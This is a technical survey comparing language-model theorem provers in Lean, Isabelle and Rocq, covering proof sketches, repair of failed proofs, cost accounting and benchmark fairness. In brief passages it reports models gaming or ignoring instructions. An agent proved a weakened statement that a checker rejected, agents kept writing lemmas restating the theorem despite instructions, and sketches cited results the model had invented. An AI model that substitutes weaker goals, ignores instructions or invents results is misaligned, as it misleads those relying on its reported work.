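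*HybridProver* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler conversion. One model writes 128 complete Isabelle proofs. If they all fail, a program replaces the proof of every subgoal with `sorry`, including proofs that may have been correct. A second model, trained to write short tactic proofs, then tries to prove these subgoals with help from Sledgehammer.

| Version | miniF2F test problems solved |
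|---|---|
| Whole-proof model alone | 37.7% |
| Tactic model alone | 34.8% |
| Problems solved by at least one of the two | 41.4% |
| Tactic model with sketches from failed proofs | 56.1% |
| Complete system | 59.4% |

Running the two models separately therefore adds less than four points to the better model's score, while having the tactic model complete the other model's sketches adds much more. Some of this gain comes from extra computation, because the tactic model can write up to 128 proofs for each hole in a sketch.

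Hu and colleagues also found that Isabelle accepted a sketch with its holes still open for about 90% of the problems. They conclude that most of the sketches are correct, but Isabelle also accepts sketches that contain false claims, so some of the other 30% may have had plans that no tactic model could complete.

### Replacing errors with holes in Lean

In *APOLLO*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) applied the idea to Lean. Their program first uses fixed rules to correct common syntax errors, such as keywords left over from Lean 3. It then removes lines that don't compile, puts `sorry` where goals remain open, and runs Lean's automation on those goals. The language model gets up to 32 attempts at each remaining goal, and the program repeats the process on the failed attempts. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a proof with six failing parts. Automation closed four of them, and the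 model proved the other two in the next round.

The table compares the best scores on miniF2F, with the average number of tokens the model wrote per problem.

| Model | Independent scripts | With APOLLO |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64.7%, 12.7 million tokens | 65.6%, 179,000 tokens |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill | 70.8%, 4.5 million tokens | 75.0%, 1.3 million tokens |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.9%, 699,000 tokens | 84.9%, 344,000 tokens |

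With repair, the weakest of these models needed about 1/70 as many tokens as without it, and the strongest needed about half as many. Three models aren't many, but the results fit the cost model's prediction that repair saves less when more of the scripts are already right.

General-purpose models also improved a great deal with APOLLO. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 24.6% of problems with 32 scripts per problem, but 40.2% with APOLLO and an average of eight scripts. Such models often wrote outdated or slightly malformed Lean, so simple syntax rules could fix a proof whose mathematics was sound.

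Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath*, refined the replacement step. Their system first writes and checks an informal proof, translates it into Lean, and allows up to four rounds of ordinary corrections. If the script still fails, a program called the Sorrifier takes over:

1. It compiles the script and selects one error.
2. It finds the smallest block that contains the error.
3. If this is a `have` block, it keeps the claim and replaces its proof with `sorry`. It replaces a `calc` block, which is a chain of equations or inequalities, as a whole. If the error isn't inside any such block, it cuts the proof off at that point and adds `sorry`.
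4. It recompiles and repeats these steps until Lean reports no errors other than the open holes.

Here is the second case of the parity theorem with a mistake in it:

```lean
  | succ k ih =>
    obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ih
    have h1 : (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1) = k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) := by
      omega
    have h2 : k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) = 2 * (m + k + 1) := by
      omega
    exact ⟨m + k + 1, h1.trans h2⟩
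```

The tactic `omega` treats each product of variables as an unknown, like the linear solver in the typed sketch of this theorem. It proves `h2` but not `h1`, because `h1` relates two different products. The Sorrifier replaces the first `omega` with `sorry`, and everything else compiles. As before, `ring` can fill the hole.

The Sorrifier recompiles after every change because an early mistake can cause errors in correct lines, so replacing all the failing lines at once would delete correct work.

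Some small mistakes still lead to large cuts. If the script misspelt `ih` in the `obtain` line, the Sorrifier would cut off the rest of the proof, because that line isn't inside a `have` block. Scripts that state their claims in separate blocks are therefore easier to salvage than long sequences of commands. On average, the Sorrifier kept 74.5% of the lines of a failed proof on miniF2F and 71.1% on ProverBench, another set of Lean problems, though individual cases ranged from 5% to 98%.

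The system then turns each hole into a separate theorem, much as Hilbert does, but has the model look for missing assumptions and counterexamples before trying to prove it. Each theorem goes through the same process as the original, starting with an informal proof. If a subgoal produces a new subgoal identical to itself, the system counts this as no progress and retries the original subgoal, up to a fixed number of times.

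### Three strategies on four Putnam problems

Qiu and colleagues tested the Sorrifier on the first four problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, with at most 128 calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro per problem. They compared it with two simpler strategies. In "discard and retry", the model writes one informal proof and then up to 128 independent Lean scripts. In "iterative repair", it writes one script and keeps correcting it using Lean's error messages.

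Discard and retry solved none of the four. The other results were:

| Problem | Iterative repair | MechMath |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 calls, $1.59 | 3 calls, $1.53 |
| A2 | not solved | 31 calls, $4.89 |
| A3 | 42 calls, $16.30 | 69 calls, $11.60 |
| A4 | 126 calls, $55.70 | 88 calls, $19.90 |

Discard and retry failed to solve A1 with 128 scripts, while iterative repair solved it in four calls. For this problem at least, seeing the errors helped far more than extra attempts.

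On A3, MechMath made more calls than iterative repair but cost less. Its calls on A3 and A4 cost around 20 cents each, compared with about 40 for iterative repair. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to context length. During iterative repair, the prompt accumulates old drafts and errors, and Lean may report hundreds of errors for a long proof. When a hole becomes its own theorem, its prompt starts short, without those drafts and errors.

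The table may compare MechMath and iterative repair under different settings. MechMath has an easy mode and a hard mode, which adds library search and written advice on failed proofs. Qiu and colleagues label the whole comparison as hard mode, but MechMath's times and costs are identical to the easy-mode figures in their main results. In hard mode, the same four problems cost $4.21, $29.00, $19.50 and $10.50. If the iterative repair runs did use hard mode, a like-for-like comparison would make MechMath even cheaper on A4 but more expensive on A1 and A3.

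The sample is also small, with one reported run on each of four problems. Iterative repair solved A4 on its 126th call, so a slightly smaller budget would have reduced its score from three to two. The test supports keeping the parts that work, but it doesn't establish whether repairs should be made in one script or as separate theorems.

MechMath solved nine of the competition's twelve problems in easy mode and eleven in hard mode. Hilbert solved one when Qiu and colleagues ran it with the same Gemini model and spending limit. The systems differ in many other ways, so the Sorrifier may account for only part of this gap.

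### When to stop repairing

Repair is useless if the plan is wrong. While working on A2, MechMath needed a lower bound for sin y on the interval from 0 to π/2. It tried to show that

(1/π)·y(π − y) ≤ (2/π)·y ≤ sin y.

The second inequality is true, but the first fails at y = 0.5, where the left side is about 0.42 and the middle expression is about 0.32. The Sorrifier had left the first inequality as a hole, which could not be filled because the inequality is false. The model found the counterexample when it checked the extracted goal, and the system returned to the whole proof instead of trying to fill the hole.

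Other bad plans contain no false claim. A theorem in ProverBench required the fact that a number with remainder 3 when divided by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. MechMath began an induction, but the induction hypothesis wasn't available in the form the next step needed. Replacing individual lines with `sorry` couldn't fix that, so the system wrote a new proof with a stronger claim, covering all numbers m ≤ n at once. The Sorrifier was then useful again, since one of the remaining gaps was only that a certain factor is positive.

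Often the only evidence that a hole is unprovable is a series of failed attempts. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model succeeds on provable holes, which is usually unknown. Suppose that a hole has a 20% chance of being unprovable. If the model proves a provable hole 70% of the time, three failures in a row raise that chance to about 90%, and it makes sense to stop. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time, the same three failures raise it to only about 26%.

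Waiting too long is also inefficient. In the cost model with p = 0.7, raising B from 30 to 300 units increases the sketch strategy's average cost from 28 to about 96.

Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, trained a small statistical model to make this decision. Their prover divides a theorem into lemmas, proves the theorem from the lemmas, and then proves each lemma it used. After at least two failed attempts at any of these targets, it estimates the probability q̂ that the next attempt will succeed and the cost ĉ of that attempt. It continues only if

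q̂ − λĉ > 0,

where λ sets how much weight to give to cost. Otherwise it discards all the lemmas and starts again with a new plan.

The prover estimates ĉ as the average length of the earlier attempts. It estimates q̂ from the number of attempts, how similar the failed proofs are, and how varied their error messages are. The model may be stuck if the same error keeps returning, or guessing if the proofs are all very different.

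Rögnvaldsson and colleagues trained the estimator on 42 PutnamBench problems and tested it on another 43. Compared with a fixed limit on attempts, it reduced the computation needed to reach the same success rate by 28.9% on average. At one setting, the fixed limit solved 44.0% of the problems, while the estimator solved 43.6% with 28% less computation. An estimator that used only the number of attempts reduced computation by 13.1%, so the content of the failures provides useful information.

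They selected problems that a larger version of their prover had already solved. A more typical collection would include problems the prover can't solve, where stopping early could save more. Their prover also can't correct a failed script, only sample a new one or change the plan. So the result is evidence about when to abandon a plan, but the best point to stop correcting a script may be different.

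When Rögnvaldsson and colleagues gave the estimator the true success probability of each target, the saving rose to 62.0%. But random errors of about five percentage points in that probability reduced the saving to 28.2%, so a prover would need very accurate estimates of its chances of success to save much more.

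## Do sketches beat full scripts with the same model and budget?

Most results so far come from systems that differ in model, budget and tools as well as in how they plan a proof, so they can't show how much the sketches contribute. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate these factors. They built a simple loop with good Lean tools and no prescribed decomposition, and compared it with systems that prescribe one, using the same models. The loop usually did about as well, often for less money, though the systems with a prescribed decomposition did better on a few hard theorems. The model could still write sketches inside the loop, so the comparison mostly tests whether the model or the system should decide when to use them.

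### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has to use the same model, because a better model can easily outweigh a better method. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested language-model agents on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 30%. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that evolves proof sketches, had resolved 9% of the same conjectures at a similar cost. But it ran on a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures don't show which method is better.

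A fair test also has to count every model used. Chung and colleagues studied nine problems that Goedel-Architect had failed to solve in 4 to 12 runs each. Goedel-Architect solved all nine once Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied an informal proof of each to plan from.

The comparison also needs equal budgets, but equal pass@k doesn't ensure this because the amount of work in one attempt varies between systems. A single attempt (pass@1) includes up to 16 blueprint revisions in Goedel-Architect, 50 rounds in AxProverBase and ten agents in the full AlphaProof Nexus.

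Token counts are a poor measure of cost because token prices differ. Providers charge less for input cached from an earlier call. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, new input costs 50 times as much as cached input, and output costs 100 times as much as cached input. A system that rereads a long conversation can therefore use many more tokens than one that keeps rewriting its proof, and still cost less.

Even an average cost in dollars can mislead if it leaves out failures. In an example from Moalla and colleagues, an attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding for $1, a 10% chance of succeeding for $100, and a 10% chance of failing after spending $100. The successful attempts cost $12 on average, but the average over all attempts is $20.80.

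A fair comparison also requires the same problem statements. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. It solved the other two only in a later run on an updated version of the benchmark, in which the maintainers had corrected one of the two statements.

Finally, the simple system has to be a good one, because almost any planning method will seem useful when compared with a loop that wastes its budget.

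### How h1 works

The loop resembles AxProverBase, but the model edits its proof instead of rewriting it:

1. The model receives a Lean file with the theorem and changes it in small steps. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and the goal at each `sorry`.
2. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib, look up definitions, and test fragments of a proof separately.
3. When the model submits the file or reaches a limit on turns, a program called SafeVerify checks the proof against the original statement.
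4. If SafeVerify rejects the proof, a second call to a language model summarizes what worked and what failed. The next round starts from the same file, with this summary in place of the old conversation.

This continues until SafeVerify accepts a proof or the money runs out. One proof took 1,123 rounds, another took 95 hours, and the longest accepted file, for a theorem in topology, had 7,124 lines.

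With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, 14 of the 23 in FormalQualBench, and 78 of 100 sampled from the problems in Formal Conjectures that mathematicians had already solved. These were the best published scores as of late August 2026, but they came from a newer model, so they don't show that the loop is better than a prescribed plan. The runs with matched models provide evidence on that question.

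### The systems that prescribe a plan

Goedel-Architect writes a blueprint of lemmas and revises it after each round of proofs. The other three systems organize the work differently.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of AlphaProof Nexus. In the basic version, independent agents each edit a Lean file and read the compiler's errors, much as in h1. The second version can also send any `sorry` to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The third instead keeps a shared database of sketches. A cheaper model compares the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns these judgements into Elo ratings, as used in chess. New attempts start mainly from highly rated sketches. The full version combines AlphaProof with the database.

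In *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026), a planning agent writes a list of statements that lead to the theorem, and a Lean agent works on them one at a time. When the Lean agent gets stuck, a checking agent judges whether the statement is correct and whether to split it. Another check confirms that a finished proof still proves the statement in the plan. Any of these checks can send the plan back for revision.

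OpenGauss, from the company Math Inc., is a set of instructions for Claude Code. The instructions tell the agent to plan, prove, review and plan again, to write several candidate proofs for each goal, and to extract lemmas when it is stuck.

### Results with the same model

The table lists the main comparisons. PutnamBench costs are averages over all problems, including failures. The other costs are averages over successes only.

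| Problems and model | h1 | System with a prescribed plan |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash, small budget | 75.6%, $0.46 | Goedel-Architect: 75.6%, $0.44 |
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash, larger budget | 598 of 672, $1.08 | Goedel-Architect: 597 of 672, $1.47 |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5%, $121 | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 76%, $317 |
| Erdős problem 125, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 16 attempts | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 50% of attempts |
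| FormalQualBench, Opus 4.6, four hours | 8 of 23 (best of four runs), $23 | OpenGauss: 8 of 23, $25 |
| FormalQualBench, Opus 4.7, four hours | 8 of 23, $18 | MerLean-Prover: 9 of 23, $101 |
| FormalQualBench, Opus 4.7, longer runs | 9 of 23, $44 | MerLean-Prover: 10 of 23, $118 |

On PutnamBench, the two systems are practically tied, differing by only one problem, and their costs are less certain than they look. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on their own hardware and estimated what the tokens would have cost from the provider, assuming that a cache would have supplied 92% of the input. At 86%, the input would have cost about 60% more. Goedel-Architect's figure of $1.47 per problem may also be too low. It is the $986 cost of the guided runs divided by 672 problems, and if that total leaves out the first, unguided run, the true figure is $1.90. Goedel-Architect also had help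 that h1 lacked, because some of the informal proofs that guided it came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model.

The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus is more favourable to h1. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems that remained open for decades, and the full AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine of them in Lean. Moalla and colleagues had detailed results for six of the nine and ran h1 16 times on each. On five of the six, h1 had a higher success rate at less than half the cost. AlphaProof Nexus's cost also excludes the computation for AlphaProof itself, which Tsoukalas and colleagues put at about $60 per problem. Counting failed runs raises h1's average cost from $121 to $138, but there is no corresponding figure for AlphaProof Nexus.

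The average cost per success leaves out the sixth problem, number 125, because h1 never solved it and its cost per success there is undefined. This omission helps h1. Over all six problems, h1's success rate was 68.75% per attempt, compared with 71.67% for the full AlphaProof Nexus. With three attempts per problem, h1's rate reached 79.73%.

Another comparison gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On the 100 solved problems from Formal Conjectures, an AlphaProof Nexus system proved 66, and h1 also proved 66, using Gemini 3.1 Pro with a limit of $25 per problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) puts the cost of the AlphaProof Nexus run at up to $100 per problem. However, that run used an unfinished version of the system, and Moalla and colleagues had to guess which model it used.

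The tie with OpenGauss overstates h1's performance. h1's four runs solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 problems, so on average it did slightly worse than OpenGauss. However, the comparison has only one published OpenGauss run, which may also have been lucky, and Moalla and colleagues had to infer that OpenGauss used Opus 4.6.

Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam, which had also given LEAP trouble, didn't require a hand-designed plan. Numina-Lean-Agent, a system built on Claude Code, had needed a special workflow for it, with separate agents for the blueprint, the sketches and the proofs, a hint from GPT-5.2, and a budget of $1,000. With GPT-5.2 alone, h1 solved all twelve Putnam problems, including A5 for $82. This isn't a matched comparison, because Numina's main model was Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.5 alone, h1 solved seven problems, and Numina solved four without its informal prover.

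### Where a prescribed plan did better

MerLean-Prover leads by one problem on FormalQualBench, which could easily be chance, since h1's score varied between 6 and 8 with Opus 4.6. The results on Burnside's theorem about permutation groups of prime degree are much stronger evidence. MerLean-Prover proved it in 3 hours and 12 minutes for $184. With the same model, h1 failed in all eleven attempts, which took 255 hours and cost about $6,000 in total. If h1 had a 24% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail eleven times in a row only about 5% of the time, so its real chance is probably below 24%.

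The successful run shows how the plan helped. The plan started with six statements. The Lean agent proved four of them and then proved a weakened version of a fifth, which the checking agent rejected. The planner restored the original content and moved part of it into a new lemma. It then split that lemma, and later three other statements, because they were too hard. In one case, the checking agent also noticed that a lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The plan grew from 6 statements to 12, 21 and finally 32, after which the Lean agent proved the rest from the bottom up.

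With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved Burnside's theorem, so a newer model can make such a plan unnecessary, but the result for Opus 4.7 still stands.

MerLean-Prover also solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam with Opus 4.7, while a single run of h1 solved eleven. With up to four attempts per problem, h1 solved the twelfth too, but its average cost rose from $26 to $106 per problem. Li and colleagues don't report what MerLean-Prover cost on this test, but it took 789 minutes in total. One run of h1 took 694 minutes, and the repeated attempts took 2,150.

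The full AlphaProof Nexus was clearly better on problem 125. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, make up at least a fixed positive share of the numbers up to N for every large N. The answer is no, and the main idea of the proof is fairly simple. Members of A below 3ᵐ are less than 3ᵐ/2, and members of B below 4ᵏ are less than 4ᵏ/3. If 3ᵐ and 4ᵏ are both close to some number N, every sum below N is therefore at most about N/2 + N/3 = 5N/6, which leaves a gap between 5N/6 and N. The proof uses this idea repeatedly to thin out the sums.

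In an example run from Tsoukalas and colleagues, AlphaProof proved every lemma in the sketch except the one that contained this argument. The model then split that lemma. One part stated that powers of 3 and 4 come close enough to each other, and another stated that gaps appear where the powers are that close. AlphaProof proved both parts.

All sixteen of h1's attempts on this problem timed out in Lean. Moalla and colleagues attribute the timeouts to h1's interface, so these failures don't show that the problem needs a more elaborate search. AlphaProof Nexus's basic version gives better evidence. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran it 100 times and grouped the runs in tens, and only one group contained a proof. The full version succeeded in half of its attempts, although each attempt also used ten agents.

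Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the four versions on the nine Erdős problems that the full version had solved. The basic version also solved all nine. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the others. The choice of problems favours the full version, since it leaves out any that only the basic version could have solved. The costs again exclude AlphaProof, though they found that adding the $60 wouldn't change the ranking by more than the margin of error.

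Even this comparison tested the value of AlphaProof and the shared database rather than sketches against full scripts, because every version of AlphaProof Nexus starts from a file with a `sorry` in it and may add more. When Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-rated failures, they often found a helper lemma that merely restated the theorem, the same fault that Kung and colleagues had seen in LEAP. The agent kept writing such lemmas even when instructed not to. Other sketches relied on supposedly known results that the model had invented.

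### Weak baselines

Chung and colleagues compared Goedel-Architect with a simple agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash with access to Lean and a Mathlib search tool. The agent made up to 32 attempts at each of 200 randomly sampled PutnamBench problems and solved 54.5% of them. Goedel-Architect solved 76.0% of the same problems with fewer tokens. This looks like strong evidence for blueprints.

But h1 solved 89.0% of the full benchmark with the same model and one attempt per problem. The samples differ, but a random sample of 200 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of more than 34 points. The blueprint's advantage over the simple agent therefore depended heavily on how that agent worked. The simple agent split its budget across 32 separate attempts, while h1 kept one file and continued from it. Summaries between rounds account for some of the gap. Without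 them, h1 solved 554 problems instead of 598 and cost almost twice as much.

The same thing happened with OpenGauss. In Math Inc.'s published run, Claude Code solved 4 of the 23 problems without OpenGauss's instructions and 8 with them, so the instructions seemed to double its score. Claude Code solved 7 when Moalla and colleagues reran it with Opus 4.6 and had a small model judge whether the work was complete.

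### How much the Lean interface matters

The largest differences in these tests are between simple loops that don't prescribe a decomposition. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems and AxProverBase solved 18.

AxProverBase's rewriting is expensive because output tokens cost the most. On the 51 problems that only h1 solved, h1 called the model 275 times and AxProverBase called it 287 times, but AxProverBase generated nearly ten times as much text. It used fewer input tokens, but almost none of them came from the cache, compared with 79% for h1.

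AxProverBase also wasted many rounds on avoidable mistakes. Of its failed compilations, 42% failed because they tried to import a file that doesn't exist, an error that Requena and colleagues had already found to be common with this model. In h1, the file already imports all of Mathlib, and h1 reverses any edit that breaks the imports. On one problem from 1972, AxProverBase spent $20 on 287 compilations, of which 175 failed because of imports and 84 because of syntax. h1 solved the same problem with 20 small edits for 15 cents.

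Moalla and colleagues then removed parts of h1 to find out which ones mattered:

| Version of h1 | PutnamBench sample (Gemini 3 Flash) | FATE-X (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and compiling only | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| All tools | 69 | 63 |
| Summary after every turn | 50 | 39 |
| Summary after 10 turns | 72 | 65 |
| Summary after 200 turns | 60 | 52 |

With any one of the search tools, or the tool for testing fragments, the model recovered most of the 20 problems lost on the PutnamBench sample. Removing one tool from the full set reduced the number of problems solved by at most four. So the model needs some way to look things up or test them, but it doesn't matter much which tool it has. Requena and colleagues had found that search was the least useful part of AxProverBase, probably because their model could search only once before writing a whole script.

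The last three rows concern context. Summarizing after every turn discards both the cache and information the model still needs. After 200 turns, the conversation takes little compute to reread but is so long that the model performs worse.

Persistence also matters. With Opus 4.8, Claude Code solved 63 FATE-X problems using its own tools and 73 using h1's prompt and Lean tools, while h1 solved 83. The gain from 73 to 83 comes from h1's loop, which makes the model continue after a rejected proof. On one problem, Claude Code submitted the same file 170 times, while h1 changed the file after each of 17 failures and then succeeded.

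These effects are several times larger than most of the differences between h1 and the planning systems. A new planning method that comes with better tools could therefore look successful even if the planning contributed nothing.

### LEVER

A newer test, reported in *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026), supports decomposition against a stronger baseline. Like LEAP, LEVER stores the search in a graph of goals and sketches, but at each step it works on the plan with the lowest predicted cost. A sketch's predicted cost is the sum of its subgoals' predicted costs, and a goal's is the lowest predicted cost among its sketches.

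It can also pay for another sketch of a goal that already has one. A language model first predicts the cost V₀ of proving the goal. If the search has since drawn k sketches with costs v₁, …, v_k, LEVER estimates the cost of a fresh one as exp(μ̂), where

μ̂ = (n·log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log v_k) / (n + k).

The number n sets how many sketches the original prediction counts as when LEVER estimates the cost of a new sketch. Suppose n = 1, the prediction was $0.40, and the first sketch will cost $1.60. The estimate for a new sketch is then √(0.40 × 1.60) = $0.80. LEVER draws a new sketch only if this estimate is lower than the current sketch's cost by a fixed factor, because small differences could be noise.

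Jain and colleagues compared LEVER with an agent from NearAI that then led the PutnamBench leaderboard. The NearAI agent works on the whole proof in a single conversation. Both systems used the same version of DeepSeek V4 Flash and had a budget of $3 per problem.

| | LEVER | NearAI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 80 problems | 96.3% | 80.0% |
| Average cost (failures count as $3) | $0.95 | $1.44 |
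| Input tokens per problem | 17.9 million | 42.0 million |
| Output tokens per problem | 0.62 million | 0.36 million |

The costs assume that both systems got 90% of their input from the cache. The real rates were 86.2% for LEVER and 93.7% for NearAI's agent, which rereads its own history. With costs recalculated at those rates, the agent solved 86.3% of the problems, and LEVER was 16% cheaper instead of 34%.

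The choice of problems may have helped LEVER. Jain and colleagues ranked PutnamBench problems by how much NearAI's agent had spent on each in an earlier run, set aside the 50 most expensive, and took their test problems from the next 100. That group probably overrepresents problems that are unusually hard for this agent. LEVER also starts with an informal proof from a separate planning step. The cost of that step is included, but the informal proof may account for part of the gain.

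LEVER's advantage seems to come mostly from shorter contexts. It writes more than the single-conversation agent but reads less than half as much, because each subgoal has its own conversation. Choosing between sketches contributed less, because LEVER rarely rejected one for being too expensive. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) found the same pattern on one software problem. A system that splits the work into a graph of lemmas proved it for $2.36, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex found much the same mathematics for $8.67. Most of the difference came from rereading a growing conversation.

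Subgoals and h1's summaries are both ways to keep contexts short. Neither team tested the other's system, and their PutnamBench scores aren't comparable because the problems, prices and model versions differ. LEVER may be no better than h1, even if it beat a long conversation.

Jain and colleagues also had to stop their model from splitting problems too much, which it did even on simple ones. LEVER requires a direct proof for any goal that it predicts will take little compute to prove, and for every goal five levels below the theorem. So the newest result in favour of decomposition comes from a system that decides for each goal whether to sketch a proof.

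### Sketches inside the loop

In h1, the model makes that decision. Its instructions suggest sketching hard proofs by breaking them into lemmas, leaving each one as `sorry` to see its goal, and then proving the pieces. The model can therefore write a sketch, fill one hole and revise the rest without special machinery.

Moalla and colleagues compared decomposition that a program imposes with decomposition that the model may use or ignore. Their results are evidence against imposing decomposition on every problem. They would be evidence against sketches only if the model had mostly avoided writing them, and Moalla and colleagues don't count how often it did.

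Codex received no lemma graph for the software problem, but its proof contained eight helper lemmas that closely matched the nine from the system that had planned its lemmas in advance. This is only one problem, and the finished proof doesn't show whether Codex stated those lemmas first or extracted them from a longer script.

A direct test would keep h1's model, tools and budget and change only the rule about sketching. In one version, the model would have to write a sketch that compiles before proving anything. In another, it couldn't use `sorry`, and in a third it could choose. Logs of the third version would also show which problems lead a model to sketch. The closest existing experiments are by Jiang and colleagues, in which only the sketches had help from Sledgehammer, and by Qiu and colleagues, which covered just four Putnam problems.

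## Does the answer change for software and for very large proofs?

The comparisons so far used mathematical theorems whose proofs fit in one file, and Moalla and colleagues limit their conclusion about h1 to that case. For software, a tool often splits the work into proof obligations before a language model is given it. Very large proofs don't fit in any model's context, so they have to be split.

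### How a program yields obligations

This short program adds up the even numbers from 2 to 2n:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + 2*i
```

Its specification has a precondition, that n is a natural number, and a postcondition, that s = n(n+1) at the end. To check it, a tool also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that s = i(i+1) and i ≤ n. The tool then computes three obligations, called verification conditions:

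| Point in the program | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 ≤ n ⊢ 0 = 0·(0+1) and 0 ≤ n |
| One pass through the loop | s = i(i+1), i ≤ n, i < n ⊢ s + 2(i+1) = (i+1)(i+2) and i+1 ≤ n |
| After the loop | s = i(i+1), i ≤ n, i ≥ n ⊢ s = n(n+1) |

If all three hold, the postcondition follows by induction on the number of passes. The middle condition contains the same equation as the induction step of the parity theorem, and the invariant serves as the induction hypothesis.

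An annotated program is therefore much like a typed sketch. Whoever writes the invariant supplies the main idea, and fixed rules produce the proof obligations, as in ProofSketcher.

Real programs have more conditions to prove. If s is a signed 32-bit integer, it can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so the tool also requires a proof that no addition overflows. That proof is possible only if the specification limits n to at most 46,340, because the result for 46,341 is too large. So however good the prover is, an obligation may be unprovable because the program or its specification is wrong.

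### Step size in ProofCoder

*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 280 verification conditions in Rocq, 200 from C programs in SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools, and 80 from Linux kernel code. Frama-C, a toolset for analysing C programs, produces conditions of this kind from annotated code.

In one example, a loop goes through an array, and its invariant is that every element before position i fits in 32 bits. The goal is to prove the same for any position j ≤ i. If j < i, the invariant applies. If j = i, the claim is already an assumption, but it is written with a defined predicate, `is_sint32`, which the proof has to unfold.

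An earlier agent, AutoRocq, found this case split but never unfolded the definition, and ran out of budget. ProofCoder first applied the invariant without the split. The remaining goal showed that j < i was needed, and ProofCoder corrected the proof. In more than half of the tasks that only ProofCoder solved, AutoRocq had tried the same key steps, so finding the overall plan was often easier than completing the proof.

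Afonso and colleagues also compared two versions of ProofCoder. One adds a single tactic per edit, and the other can write a whole proof or a long piece of one. Each could use up to 200,000 uncached tokens per lemma. The table gives the number of lemmas solved and the average cost per lemma.

| Lemmas and model | One tactic per edit | Whole proof or long piece |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from SV-COMP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 111, $0.52 | 113, $0.35 |
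| 200 from SV-COMP, GPT-6 Sol | 119, $0.09 | 120, $0.08 |
| 80 from Linux, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34, $1.18 | 31, $0.97 |
| 80 from Linux, GPT-6 Sol | 46, $0.29 | 48, $0.18 |

The two versions never differ by more than three lemmas. The whole-proof version costs less because it calls the model less often, but it has to make up for the goals it isn't shown. On SV-COMP with GPT-6 Sol, it made 206 requests to inspect a proof state, compared with six for the other version.

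This experiment measures step size and doesn't test sketches. Both versions can state intermediate claims, but neither may use Rocq's counterpart of `sorry`, so both write full tactic scripts.

Keeping the working part of a failed proof mattered much more. When the whole-proof version had to start again after every error, GPT-6 Sol solved 81 SV-COMP lemmas instead of 120, and 24 Linux lemmas instead of 48. The average cost on SV-COMP more than doubled.

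### Splitting a specification into lemmas

Some benchmarks state the whole specification as one Lean theorem, so the prover has to find the pieces itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, write this theorem as

∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)),

where C is the program, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. One of their examples is a function that takes a list in which one number occurs once and all others twice, and returns the single number. The finished proof has six lemmas. One shows that a helper function defined in the program really counts occurrences, and another that the precondition guarantees a number with count one.

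Li and colleagues argue that theorems about programs are harder to split than mathematical ones. Models are trained on many textbook proofs but very few texts that explain how to prove a program correct. Each program also defines its own functions, and Mathlib has no lemmas about them. The proofs mostly need induction over lists and reasoning about cases or machine integers, and training on algebra includes little of this.

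Their system scores every proposed split of a goal G into lemmas L₁, …, L_k. The score is 0 unless Lean accepts a proof of G from the lemmas and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them. Otherwise the score is

r = max(1 − d̄/d(G), 0), with d̄ = T·log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(L_k)/T)).

Here d(G) is the number of logical and program operators in G. For small T, d̄ is close to the operator count of the largest lemma, so a split scores well only if every lemma is much simpler than the goal. In the list example, the goal has 18 operators and two proposed lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, d̄ is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54.

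This measure suits programs better than mathematics. When Li and colleagues computed r for theorems that people had already split into lemmas, it was positive for 9 of 14 program-correctness theorems but zero for all 10 theorems from Mathlib. A program's postcondition often unfolds into many operators, and a lemma can isolate one of its properties. But a useful mathematical lemma may be as long as the theorem.

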